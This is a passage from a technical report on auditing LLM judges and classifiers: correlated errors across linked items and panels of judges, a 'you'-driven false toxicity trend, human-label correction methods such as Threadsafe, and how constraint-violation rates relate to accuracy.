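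Sheaf methods can also measure the size of a conflict. *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* (2026) describes Robinson's consistency radius as the smallest change that restores a global section. If we measure a change by the largest shift in any one probability, the radius for 0.1, 0.1 and 0.35 is 0.05, since 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30 fit a joint distribution. *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures* (2026) builds a hypothesis test on this radius, which could help separate inconsistency from noise, but it applies the test to models of sense data. Shavit chose the contextual fraction because the usual test from sheaf cohomology sometimes finds no obstruction in judgements that fit no joint distribution.

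Software for language models has started to use sheaves too. *PAGR* (2026) uses them to check whether the facts a model retrieves can fit together, and *SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026) uses them to find contradictions in an agent's memory. In the second paper's example, an agent remembers "the API uses REST" from one project and "the API uses GraphQL" from another. Two projects can use different interfaces, so these memories contradict each other only if they are about the same API. If the auditor links them when they are not, the sheaf can show a contradiction that doesn't exist.

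None of these sheaf papers reports a test on a judge, reward model or classifier, but ordinary graph methods have been tested on judges. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) looked for preference cycles in the verdicts of language-model judges and found them in up to 6.7% of samples, depending on the judge. It then used a quick heuristic to choose which comparisons to remove so that no cycles remained. For a judge that ranks overlapping batches, an auditor could start with the cycle search and then use Sargsyan's list to decide which calls to repeat.

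## When linked items share the same mistake

The checks so far detect labels that contradict each other. A common shortcut is to treat a label as more reliable when linked items have the same one. This works only if linked items tend to have the same true label and the evaluator's errors on them are independent. The errors often aren't independent, because linked items often share surface features, and an evaluator that misreads a feature will misread it wherever it occurs.

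### What a neighbour's agreement is worth

Suppose the labels are "toxic" and "not toxic", neighbours have the same true label 80% of the time, and the evaluator gets 10% of labels wrong, independently. If the evaluator has labelled an item correctly, it will give a neighbour the same label with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it has labelled the item wrongly, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the item's label is right by 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8, which raises the probability from 90% to 96%.

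Now suppose the errors cluster, so that when the evaluator is wrong about an item, it is also wrong about the neighbour 70% of the time. If its overall error rate stays at 10%, the probability of agreement becomes 0.78 when the evaluator is right about the item and 0.62 when it is wrong. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the evaluator is right by only 1.26, which raises the probability from 90% to 92%.

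How often neighbours share a true label matters just as much. If they did so only half the time, agreement would provide no evidence for a label, and below half it would be evidence against the label. This could happen when an evaluator labels comments as for or against a policy, since people often reply to disagree.

*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence for the shortcut. Its method, CANE, uses a language model to label some of the papers or web pages in a graph by topic, then estimates without gold labels where to trust the model. For each labelled item, it finds the share of labelled neighbours that carry the same label, counting both linked items and items with similar content as neighbours. The team tested this share by comparing it with gold labels. The language model's labels came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date.

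| Dataset | Labels that are correct | Agreement around correct labels | Agreement around wrong labels | Correct if one random neighbour agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 65% | 78.6% | 24.7% | 86% |
| Cora | 68% | 68.6% | 42.7% | 77% |
| PubMed | 88% | 86.8% | 66.7% | 91% |
| WikiCS | 67% | 47.7% | 20.6% | 82% |
| DBLP | 69% | 54.8% | 41.1% | 75% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three, if the overall accuracy also holds for the items in the test. On every dataset, neighbours agreed with correct labels more often than with wrong ones, so the shortcut is informative, and on CiteSeer it is very informative. On PubMed, one neighbour's agreement raises the chance that a label is correct by only about 3 points, while a disagreement lowers it from 88% to 74%.

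On PubMed, GPT-3.5-turbo's wrong labels match 67% of their neighbours, far more than independent errors would produce. PubMed has three classes, and 80% of its links join papers of the same class. If the errors were independent and split evenly between the two wrong classes, a wrong label would match about 14% of its neighbours. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap, because a paper on the border between two topics can have neighbours that really belong to the class the model gave it.

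In one cluster of Cora papers, 96% belonged to a single class and GPT-3.5-turbo labelled none of them correctly, yet its labels were almost unanimous. An auditor who relied on agreement would have trusted this cluster more than most. Thapaliya and colleagues acknowledge that their method, CANE, needs neighbours' errors to be at least partly independent. They also tested only graphs in which most links join items of the same class. When they replaced the labels with ones from GPT-5.4 mini, CANE still beat the strongest rival method in eight of ten comparisons. They did not repeat the agreement test for the newer model.

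### How the word "you" produced a trend

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) traces the cause and effect of a mistake that current evaluators share. Much of what researchers believe about toxic conversations, such as that longer ones are more toxic, comes from labels by Perspective, a Google classifier that shuts down at the end of 2026. Language models will probably replace it, and Yue and Vance ask whether labels from these models would show the same patterns. The study covers seven models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B, OLMo-2 7B, Granite 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

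The main pattern is how toxicity changes with reply depth. As reported in the opening section, across 1.25 million news comments, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level under the crowd's labels and rises by 0.93 under Haiku's. On a 5% sample of the articles, it rises by 1.24 points under Sonnet's labels and falls by 0.16 under the crowd's.

Haiku's false flags become more common deeper in a thread mostly because replies there use more second-person address. Haiku labels the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same comment with "they" in place of "you". Its false-flag rate rises from 12% for comments with no second-person words to 51% for those with four or more, while the rate for a single crowd rater, judged against the other raters, rises only from 6% to 10%. Second-person words appear in 23% of non-toxic opening comments and 61% of non-toxic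 comments six or more replies down. Among comments with the same number of these words, Haiku's false-flag rate does not rise with depth.

Haiku may be detecting rudeness that the raters missed. Yue and Vance looked at comments that no rater had marked as toxic or as any subtype of toxicity, such as an insult. Even among these comments, Haiku's flag rate rose from 8% to 43% as the number of second-person words increased. A separate group of raters, who saw each reply together with its parent comment, also reported no rise with depth.

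Yue and Vance tested whether the words themselves cause the flags by using a fixed rule to change "you" to "they" or "them" in all 24,116 second-person comments in the sample. The models then labeled the originals and the rewrites in one shuffled batch. Haiku's distortion (its slope minus the crowd's) fell by two thirds, from 1.23 points per level on the originals to 0.40 on the rewrites. The distortion disappeared when they compared only comments within the same thread. Sonnet's overall distortion fell by 73%. The reverse edit, from "they" to "you", raised Haiku's flag rate on clearly non-toxic deep replies from 9.8% to 14.6%.

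The experiment's one gap is that no human judged the rewritten comments. Turning "you" into "they" may soften a real insult, and it lowered Haiku's flag rate on toxic comments from 74% to 65%. But softened insults can't explain why Haiku also flagged fewer harmless comments.

The obvious remedies increased the distortion. Showing Haiku the parent comment enlarged it among replies, as described earlier. In that setting, rewriting both comments removed only 25% of the distortion among replies where either comment addresses someone, so something in the exchange besides the pronouns also affects Haiku's ratings. With the original prompt, the distortion on the sample was 1.24 points per level. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic added 0.26, and letting it reason at length before answering added 0.83.

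The bias also appears outside news comments, but it doesn't always make false flags rise with depth. When Haiku checked comments on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages for abuse, hate speech or personal attacks, it wrongly flagged those containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than others. False flags clearly rose with depth only on Gab. In dialogues between people and chatbots, where most turns address the other party at every stage, a second-person word made almost no difference to Haiku's error rate.

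### Which errors can create a pattern

Yue and Vance give an exact formula for the distortion. It applies to any pattern L that is a weighted sum of the labels with weights adding up to zero, as the slope on depth is. Let TPR be the share of toxic comments that the evaluator flags and FPR the share of non-toxic ones. Then

L(evaluator) − L(gold) = (TPR − FPR − 1) × L(gold) + S_FP + S_TP

The first term is the effect of unstructured errors, which are equally common everywhere in the graph. They multiply the true pattern by TPR − FPR, so they can shrink a pattern but not reverse it, as long as the evaluator flags toxic comments more often than non-toxic ones. S_FP measures how closely the false positives follow the graph. It is the sum of weight × (flag − FPR) over all non-toxic comments, where flag is 1 or 0. S_TP is the same sum over toxic comments, with TPR in place of FPR. Only S_FP and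 S_TP can create or reverse a pattern.

Yue and Vance's small example shows how little structure is enough. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, and each depth has the same number of comments. An evaluator finds 80% of the toxic ones everywhere, but it wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic ones at depth 0 and one point more at each level. The share of comments it flags at depth d is

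0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × (5% + d × 1%) = 12.5% + d × 0.9%

It therefore shows a rise of 0.9 points per level where there is none, and the whole rise comes from S_FP. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Many researchers would accept this value for a subjective label like toxicity.

Haiku flags about 65% of toxic comments (TPR) and 19% of non-toxic ones (FPR), so unstructured errors alone would multiply the crowd's slope of −0.12 by TPR − FPR, or 0.46, giving about −0.06. Structured false positives account for 90% of the distance from the crowd's slope to Haiku's slope of +0.93. A standard correction divides the evaluator's slope by TPR − FPR, which removes the shrinkage from unstructured errors but enlarges the other two terms. For Haiku, it gives 0.93 / 0.46, or about 2.02 points per level, more than twice the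 uncorrected slope.

An auditor can measure the false-positive term with what Yue and Vance call a placebo statistic. The auditor computes the pattern from the evaluator's flags on only the comments that humans called non-toxic. If the false-positive rate does not vary with depth, the slope is zero. Haiku's slope was 1.02 points per level, and a single crowd rater's was 0.01.

The same idea can be used to test whether neighbours' errors are independent. Among replies where both the reply and its parent are non-toxic, Haiku flagged the reply 1.83 times as often when it had flagged the parent as when it had not. If the errors were independent, the ratio would be 1. Given Haiku's overall false-positive rate, a ratio of 1.83 means it had roughly a 30% chance of falsely flagging a reply if it had falsely flagged the parent, and a 16% chance otherwise. Borderline comments can cluster in some threads,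 which can raise the ratio for humans too, so Haiku's ratio needs to be compared with a human benchmark. A single human rater's ratio was 1.43.

Haiku labelled each of these comments separately, so no other comment could have influenced the label. It would pass the locality test described earlier, but its errors on neighbouring comments would still be correlated because those comments are similar.

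### What a high kappa leaves open

Kappa depends on how many errors an evaluator makes, but a pattern also depends on where those errors fall. An evaluator that flags as many of the 1.25 million comments as the crowd does and reaches a kappa of 0.9 has about 8,800 false positives and as many misses. Yue and Vance prove that such an evaluator can produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, depending on where its errors fall. Given Haiku's actual numbers of true and false positives, the crowd's slope could have been anywhere from −3.57 to +8.81.

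These are worst cases, and real evaluators' errors don't fall where they would do the most damage. In six of the seven sets of comments that Yue and Vance tested, evaluators with a higher kappa tended to distort the slope less. Classifiers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed a pattern's sign. But kappa was a poor guide for choosing among the language models, as the next table shows. In the table, each model flags about as many comments as the crowd does, and the two Claude models rate toxicity from 0 to 100. The third column compares false-positive rates for comments with four or more second-person words and comments with none.

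| Model | Kappa | Ratio of false-positive rates | Distortion of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | 4.3 | +0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | 5.1 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 5.0 | +0.26 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 3.3 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | 3.6 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.24 | 4.0 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 3.3 | +0.19 |

The two models that agree best with the crowd distort the slope most. Only Gemma's distortion is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing a prompt by its agreement with the crowd, measured by kappa, would have been no safer than choosing a model that way. Of four prompts tried on Haiku, the one with eight labelled examples agreed best but raised the distortion by 0.29.

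### Asking more judges

A second judge's agreement is worth more than a neighbour's only if the two judges make different mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This is the same adjustment that raised the number of checks when triples came from one prompt. As n grows, the value can't exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. All nine were right on another 290. A unanimous verdict could therefore have been wrong up to 15% of the time, depending on how often the nine chose the same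 wrong label.

Studies of other panels report similar figures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent judges on pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt that labeled products for online shops were worth about 2.6. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. The panel still did better than any of its members, which is a reason to keep using panels but give their combined votes less weight.

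Some of the apparent correlation can come from the gold labels. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite choose between pairs of chatbot answers that one user had already voted on. When all three picked a winner, all three disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. But if the user made an odd choice, three good judges would all disagree with it. When Han and Kim pooled the votes for each pair of chatbots, which averages out odd choices, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23.

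Ignoring the correlation between judges' errors can change the verdict as well as the confidence in it. Suppose an item is equally likely to be toxic or not toxic before any judge labels it. Two judges that are each right 70% of the time label it toxic, and a third that is right 80% of the time labels it not toxic. If the errors are independent, the odds that the item is toxic are (7/3)² / 4 = 1.36, so toxic is the more likely label. If the first two judges always make the same mistakes, their two labels count as one, the odds are (7/3) / 4 = 0.58, and not toxic is more likely. A factor graph can double-count neighbouring labels in the same way.

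*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) accounts for the correlation between judges when combining their votes. An Ising model has one term for each judge's tendency to vote "toxic" and one for each pair of judges' tendency to do so together. If the pair terms are the same for toxic and non-toxic items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence. If they differ, the amount of agreement is also evidence of whether an item is toxic. In an extreme case, every judge votes "toxic" half the time whether or not the item is toxic, but the judges tend to vote as a block only on toxic items. A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, while a method that uses the size of the majority can identify almost every item correctly if there are enough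 judges.

The Ising approach did better than classical voting methods on relevance, toxicity and summary tasks, with six judges that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. But it can't correct a bias that all the judges share. If they all flag a harmless comment as toxic because it contains the word "you", their votes look the same as they would for a toxic comment.

A similar problem arises when one judge scores one item on several criteria. Five good marks for an essay could all reflect one overall impression, which educational researchers call a halo. Sunkavalli measured this halo in the 12 models described earlier as the correlation between a judge's marks for five writing skills, after accounting for the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each skill. Marking each skill in a separate call halved the halo. The planned comparison suggested that the models'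 halo was at least as large as that of trained human raters, but a closer check on the same marking scheme found no credible excess. Either way, an auditor shouldn't count marks from one call as independent evidence.

### Putting human labels where the pattern depends on them

An auditor needs gold labels on both ends of some links to find out whether an evaluator's errors are correlated across linked items. Yue and Vance prove that labelling at most one comment per thread can never give an unbiased estimate of how often toxic comments get toxic replies, and the same limit applies to estimating how errors are correlated.

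To detect a dependence as strong as Haiku's four times out of five at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 540 labelled pairs in which both comments are non-toxic. About 290 are enough if the auditor chooses the pairs so that the evaluator has flagged half of the parents. The auditor can then compare error rates by features that neighbours are likely to share, such as address, length, topic or author, and edit the suspected feature to see whether the evaluator's labels change.

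When the goal is to measure a pattern, the human labels can also correct the evaluator's answer. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, first spends a tenth of the budget on human labels for a pilot sample. It then fits a model that predicts each comment's gold label from the evaluator's score, the scores of some lightweight classifiers and the comment's place in the conversation. It collects the remaining labels in four rounds and refits the model as they arrive.

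The chance of selecting comment i is roughly proportional to |wᵢ| × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where wᵢ is the comment's weight in the pattern and pᵢ its predicted probability of being toxic. For the slope on depth, this favours comments far from the average depth whose labels are hard to predict. Every comment keeps some chance of selection, in case the model is wrongly sure of it. The estimate of the pattern is

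Σ wᵢpᵢ + Σ wᵢ(Zᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ

where the first sum covers all comments and the second only those with human labels, Zᵢ is the human label (1 for toxic, 0 otherwise) and πᵢ is the chance of selection. Suppose the model gives each of 100 comments a 30% chance of being toxic, so it predicts 30 toxic comments. The auditor samples them with probability 0.1, and humans find two toxic comments among ten, where the model expected three. The correction is (2 − 3) / 0.1 = −10, and the estimate becomes 20.

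Because the auditor knows the selection probabilities, the correction removes the model's error on average, however bad the evaluator is. A misleading evaluator can widen the interval but can't bias the estimate of a weighted sum such as the slope.

Yue and Vance tested Threadsafe in simulated audits on comments that already had gold labels, so they could check how often a 95% interval contained the right value. The next table gives this coverage for audits with 250 labels, averaged over many combinations of evaluator, comment set and pattern. The last column compares typical interval widths in audits with 1,000 to 8,000 labels.

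| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Threadsafe's width as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | |
| Active inference | 94.4% | 85% | 0.81 |
| DSL | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Uniform sample of human labels | 90.3% | 59% | 0.51 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 |

PPI++ and DSL also use human labels to correct predictions, but they choose which comments to label uniformly at random. Active inference is more likely to select comments that matter to the pattern and on which the evaluator is uncertain. A more familiar fix did far worse. It adjusts the evaluator's scores to match a sample of human labels, then uses the adjusted scores for every comment. Its intervals contained the right value in 21% of audits with 250 labels and 5% with 8,000, because more labels narrowed the interval around a wrong answer.

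On the news comments, 1,000 labels gave an interval for the slope of about ±0.54 points per level. The crowd's slope is −0.12, so this interval is narrow enough to rule out Haiku's +0.93. Even with 8,000 labels and an interval of ±0.16, an auditor couldn't tell the crowd's slight fall from no change. Measuring how toxicity passes from comments to replies takes more labels. On the news comments, an audit typically needed 8,000 to 16,000 labels to detect an evaluator's error in that pattern, and in six of 14 cases 16,000 were not enough.

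The coverage figures come from the same collections that Yue and Vance used to choose Threadsafe's settings, although coverage was just as good for four classifiers they had not used in making that choice. The intervals also rely on the auditor fixing the budget in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose intervals stay valid even if the auditor stops as soon as they are narrow enough. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. But it estimates only an average over independent items. An auditor could use it to estimate what share of comments is toxic, but would need a design that follows the threads to answer a question about depth or replies.

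## What a violation rate says about accuracy

If a constraint is broken, at least one of its labels must be wrong, so violations set a minimum on the number of errors but no useful maximum. Published empirical results seem to conflict on whether evaluators with fewer violations also tend to be more accurate.

### How many errors the violations prove

One wrong label can break several constraints, so there can be more violations than errors. To find a minimum number of errors, the auditor can pick violated constraints that have no items in common. Each contains a different wrong label, so there are at least as many errors as constraints picked.

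Suppose an evaluator labels 50 statements and their negations true or false, 100 items in all, and gives the same label to both members of 12 pairs. Each of those 12 pairs contains exactly one error. In the other 38 pairs the labels are opposite, so both are right or both are wrong. The evaluator could therefore have made anywhere from 12 errors to 12 + 76 = 88, which puts its accuracy between 12% and 88%. With no violations, it could have made anywhere from 0 to 100 errors.

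A narrower estimate needs an assumption about the errors. If each label is independently wrong with probability e, a pair breaks the rule with probability 2e(1 − e). A violation rate of 24% then gives an error rate of 14%, or 86% if the evaluator is usually wrong. But a model that has learned something false will often mislabel both the statement and its negation. Such a pair doesn't break the rule, so 14% is probably too low.

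When violated constraints overlap, the auditor can keep one, discard all those that share an item with it, and repeat with the rest. The number kept is a lower bound on the number of wrong labels, though a different choice of constraints might give a higher one. The smallest number of label changes that would satisfy every constraint is also a lower bound, and it is at least as high. For example, if no two of three statements can both be true and the evaluator labels all three true, each pair violates a constraint. Any two of these constraints share a statement, so the first method proves only one error, even though at least two labels must be wrong.

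For pairwise verdicts, Feng and colleagues use a bound of this stronger kind, the distance to the nearest ranking. On their hard set, it implies that at least 13.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and at least 29.6% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, were wrong.

The bound fails if a link is false. If reviewers reject three of the 12 pairs because the "negation" isn't a true negation, the violations prove only nine errors. The bound also fails if the constraint is only a preference or a tendency. Neighbouring comments often deserve the same label, but different labels don't prove an error. A cycle proves an error only if the correct verdicts form a ranking. Random noise doesn't invalidate the bound, since a wrong label caused by noise is still an error on that run. To bound the errors in an evaluator's usual answers, the auditor should count violations using the label it gives each item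 most often across runs.

### Evaluators that pass and are useless

An evaluator that answers 0.5 to everything passes six of the eight forecasting checks tabulated earlier. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, paraphrases get the same probability, and no event gets a higher probability than one it implies. It fails the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), because 0.25 isn't 0.5, and the rule P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A), because 0.5 isn't 1. An audit without those two rules would give it a perfect score. An evaluator could pass all eight checks by treating basic statements as independent, giving each a probability of 0.5, and calculating the probabilities of compound statements correctly.

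A judge that always prefers the shorter answer never produces a cycle, and its verdicts stay the same when a comparison is repeated or the answers are reordered. It can also look moderately accurate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that preferring the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of the pairs in the RewardBench benchmark. Across four public sets of pairs, predictors that used only surface features such as length and punctuation matched 55% to 67% of the labels.

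A wrong rule applied consistently is just as hard to detect. A classifier that flagged every comment containing "you" could give the same label on every run and the opposite answer when asked whether the comment was not toxic. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge that ranks the candidates at random and answers every comparison from that ranking. It produces no circular triads, but a second run would expose it by producing a different order. A judge that ranked candidates alphabetically would also produce no circular triads, and its order would be the same on every run.

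A model can also avoid contradictions by abstaining, as the earlier results for Qwen2.5-3B showed. Mohammad and Hasan counted a model's verdict as firm only if the model gave a conclusion or its negation a probability of at least 0.6 and a lead of at least 0.1. Otherwise they counted the answer as "uncertain", which was correct for 62 of the 204 problems.

| Model | Average excess over 1 | Firm verdicts | Accuracy on all problems | Accuracy of firm verdicts |
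|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.195 | 41.7% | 44.1% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.166 | 30.9% | 40.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.025 | 7.4% | 38.2% | 80.0% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.698 | 79.4% | 34.3% | 34.6% |

The larger Qwen model had 85% less excess probability than the smaller one but was slightly less accurate overall. Its 80% accuracy on firm verdicts is based on only 15 problems. The models are too small and old for these figures to predict how a current judge would behave.

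An evaluator that gives 0.5 to both a conclusion and its negation has no violations, and its two probabilities sum to exactly 1. Reporting the sum can therefore miss an evaluator that takes no position, which only the share of firm verdicts reveals.

### Evidence that consistent evaluators are more accurate

Feng and colleagues compared the consistency of 13 judges with their error rates on questions with gold labels. They used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where each pair contains a correct answer and a worse one written to look appealing. The rank correlation between error rates and order-swap failures was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the judges identically. On 599 of the team's own questions, with gold labels from RewardBench 2, it was 0.89. The distance to the nearest ranking gave almost the same correlations, 0.79 and 0.88, but this adds little because order-swap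 failures account for most of that distance.

With 13 judges, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.94. The judges also ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a strong correlation is easier to find among judges of very different ability.

Data from Norman and colleagues support the same conclusion, although their study is called *Reliability without Validity*. When a verdict changes with the order of the answers, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the error rate must be at least half the share of verdicts that change. The table compares this lower bound with the share of verdicts that did not match the correct label on JudgeBench, in tests from March and April 2026.

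| Judge | Changed when order swapped | Lower bound on error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.5% | 5.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 30.4% |
| GLM-5 | 22.7% | 11.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3% | 12.7% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36.7% | 18.4% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.0% | 19.0% | 32.4% |

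Across these eight judges, the rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.90. The judges aren't a random sample, since three of them are the ones whose swap failures rose most from MT-Bench to the harder JudgeBench. The bound accounts for only 25% to 59% of the errors. The trend also has exceptions, such as GLM-5, which failed more swaps than GPT-5.4-mini but made a third fewer errors.

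The main evidence for probabilities comes from Paleka and colleagues (2024), who found that forecasting models with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Even a moderate correlation would be useful, because an auditor can check consistency immediately but has to wait for the events to compute a Brier score. The later results on Qwen3-8B, where training helped on implication but not on negation, suggest that the correlation may depend on the rule.

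Pokharel and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about rankings. In simulations with a known true ranking, the coefficient of consistency and the agreement between rankings from separate runs both rose with the number of candidates. On real housing and emergency cases, the coefficient levelled off while the agreement kept rising. Collecting more comparisons in the simulations also increased agreement without changing the expected coefficient. But agreement between runs doesn't show that a ranking is accurate, because a judge can reproduce a wrong ranking every time.

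### Inconsistency on close pairs costs little

One argument against using consistency as a guide to accuracy is that most violations involve texts of similar quality, which matter least to the final ranking (Brocai and Becker, *Pair Difficulty Matters*, 2026). In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference between the two texts' strengths. If two texts differ by 0.1 in strength, the better one should win 52.5% of the time, and a reversal changes the log-likelihood by only 0.1. If they differ by 3, the better one should win 95.3% of the time, and the change is 3.

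One simulation compared judges that each agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60% of pairs but erred on different pairs. The more a judge erred on pairs whose items were far apart, the worse its ranking matched the true one, even though its agreement with the human stayed at 60%.

They then had six real judges compare 200 school texts for readability, showing each pair in both orders. Teachers' comparisons supplied the gold ranking.

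| Judge | Same verdict after swap, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

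Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the two texts were swapped, yet its ranking was nearly as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. When a verdict changes with the order, the two results amount to a tie. Gemma's remaining verdicts, mostly on texts far apart in the ranking, were enough to recover much of it. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano were almost equally consistent, but mini's ranking was much more accurate.

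The same judges also compared 200 student essays, which gives 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Across these, ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the furthest pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs, and −0.61 with the rate of intransitive triads. Only the correlation for the furthest pairs was statistically significant.

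That is weak evidence that overall consistency doesn't matter. Even if the 12 points were independent, which they aren't, a correlation of 0.56 would have an interval from about 0 to 0.86, which includes both no relationship and the 0.80 that Feng and colleagues found on LLMBar. The result for intransitivity is also little evidence about true cycles, because no judge produced a measurable share of them. Most of the intransitive triads consisted of two ties and a win, a pattern that needn't be a mistake.

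### Stable verdicts can still be wrong

Repeating a verdict is a weaker property than satisfying constraints between items, and a poorer guide to accuracy. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts in the tests by Norman and colleagues, but it had the highest error rate in the JudgeBench table above.

Chen and colleagues draw a broader distinction between invariance and sensitivity. Invariance is how often a judge keeps its verdict after a harmless edit. Sensitivity is how often it changes its verdict after an edit that changes the correct one. They show how to construct a judge with any chosen pair of these rates, which proves that neither rate limits the other. The proof doesn't show whether the two are related among the judges people actually use.

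They therefore tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. A meaningful edit might extend a finding from one river basin to all basins or delete a "may". Three human annotators labelled every edit, and the team kept only those that a majority agreed had the intended effect. To compare the judges fairly, the team set a threshold on each judge's scores so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of harmless edits.

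At those thresholds, average invariance was 94.5%, but average sensitivity was only 31.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 9.3%. The judges detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers but only 21.0% of deleted hedges. With a looser threshold, they would have detected more of these changes but also reacted to more harmless edits.

This is a reason for a consistency audit to include constraints that require the answer to change, such as negation. But passing a negation check does not show that the evaluator detects a deleted hedge, because the claims with and without the hedge can have different correct labels without being negations of each other.

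Verdicts can also be stable while the reasons for them vary. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, checked texts from two simulated human-resources tools against lists of yes/no questions. Each judge evaluated each text 90 times at temperature 0. Average agreement on the verdicts was above 99%. But when the question was whether a performance review had at most 200 words, the most common reason appeared in only 19% of runs, because the judges gave different word counts.

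A wrong count can still lead to the right verdict. A judge that counts 110 words and then 135 in a 120-word review will correctly pass it both times. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, but the varying counts suggest that verdicts would be unreliable for reviews close to the limit. Ordinary code can count the words exactly, so this check doesn't need a judge. For questions about tone, variation in the reasons is harder to interpret, since a judge can cite different but equally good examples.

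### Comparing evaluators and changing one

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because evaluators make both random errors, which break constraints, and systematic errors, which can satisfy them. A more capable model usually makes fewer of both, so across a wide range of evaluators, lower violation rates go with higher accuracy. But reducing one evaluator's violations won't necessarily make it as accurate as a more capable model with the same violation rate.

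Suppose an evaluator usually gives the wrong label to a share s of statements and the matching wrong label to their negations. Each label also flips at random with probability r. The violation rate on negation pairs is 2r(1 − r), which doesn't depend on s, and the error rate is s(1 − r) + (1 − s)r.

| Evaluator | Wrong usual answers (s) | Random flips (r) | Violation rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
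| Weaker | 20% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| Stronger | 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Weaker, with random flips removed | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Of the first two evaluators, the one with fewer violations is more accurate. Removing the weaker evaluator's random flips eliminates its violations and makes it somewhat more accurate, but it still makes more errors than the stronger one. Choosing between them by violation rate would now mean choosing the less accurate one.

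Violations still help find errors within one evaluator's labels. In the example with 50 statements and their negations, half of the labels in the 12 broken pairs are wrong. If the errors were independent, only about 3% of the other labels would be wrong. Systematic errors could make that percentage much higher, and an auditor could not detect this from the violations.

### How to report an audit

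A violation rate is hard to interpret without the information needed to judge its size. A report on the 50 negation pairs might contain the following, with invented figures for everything except the violations:

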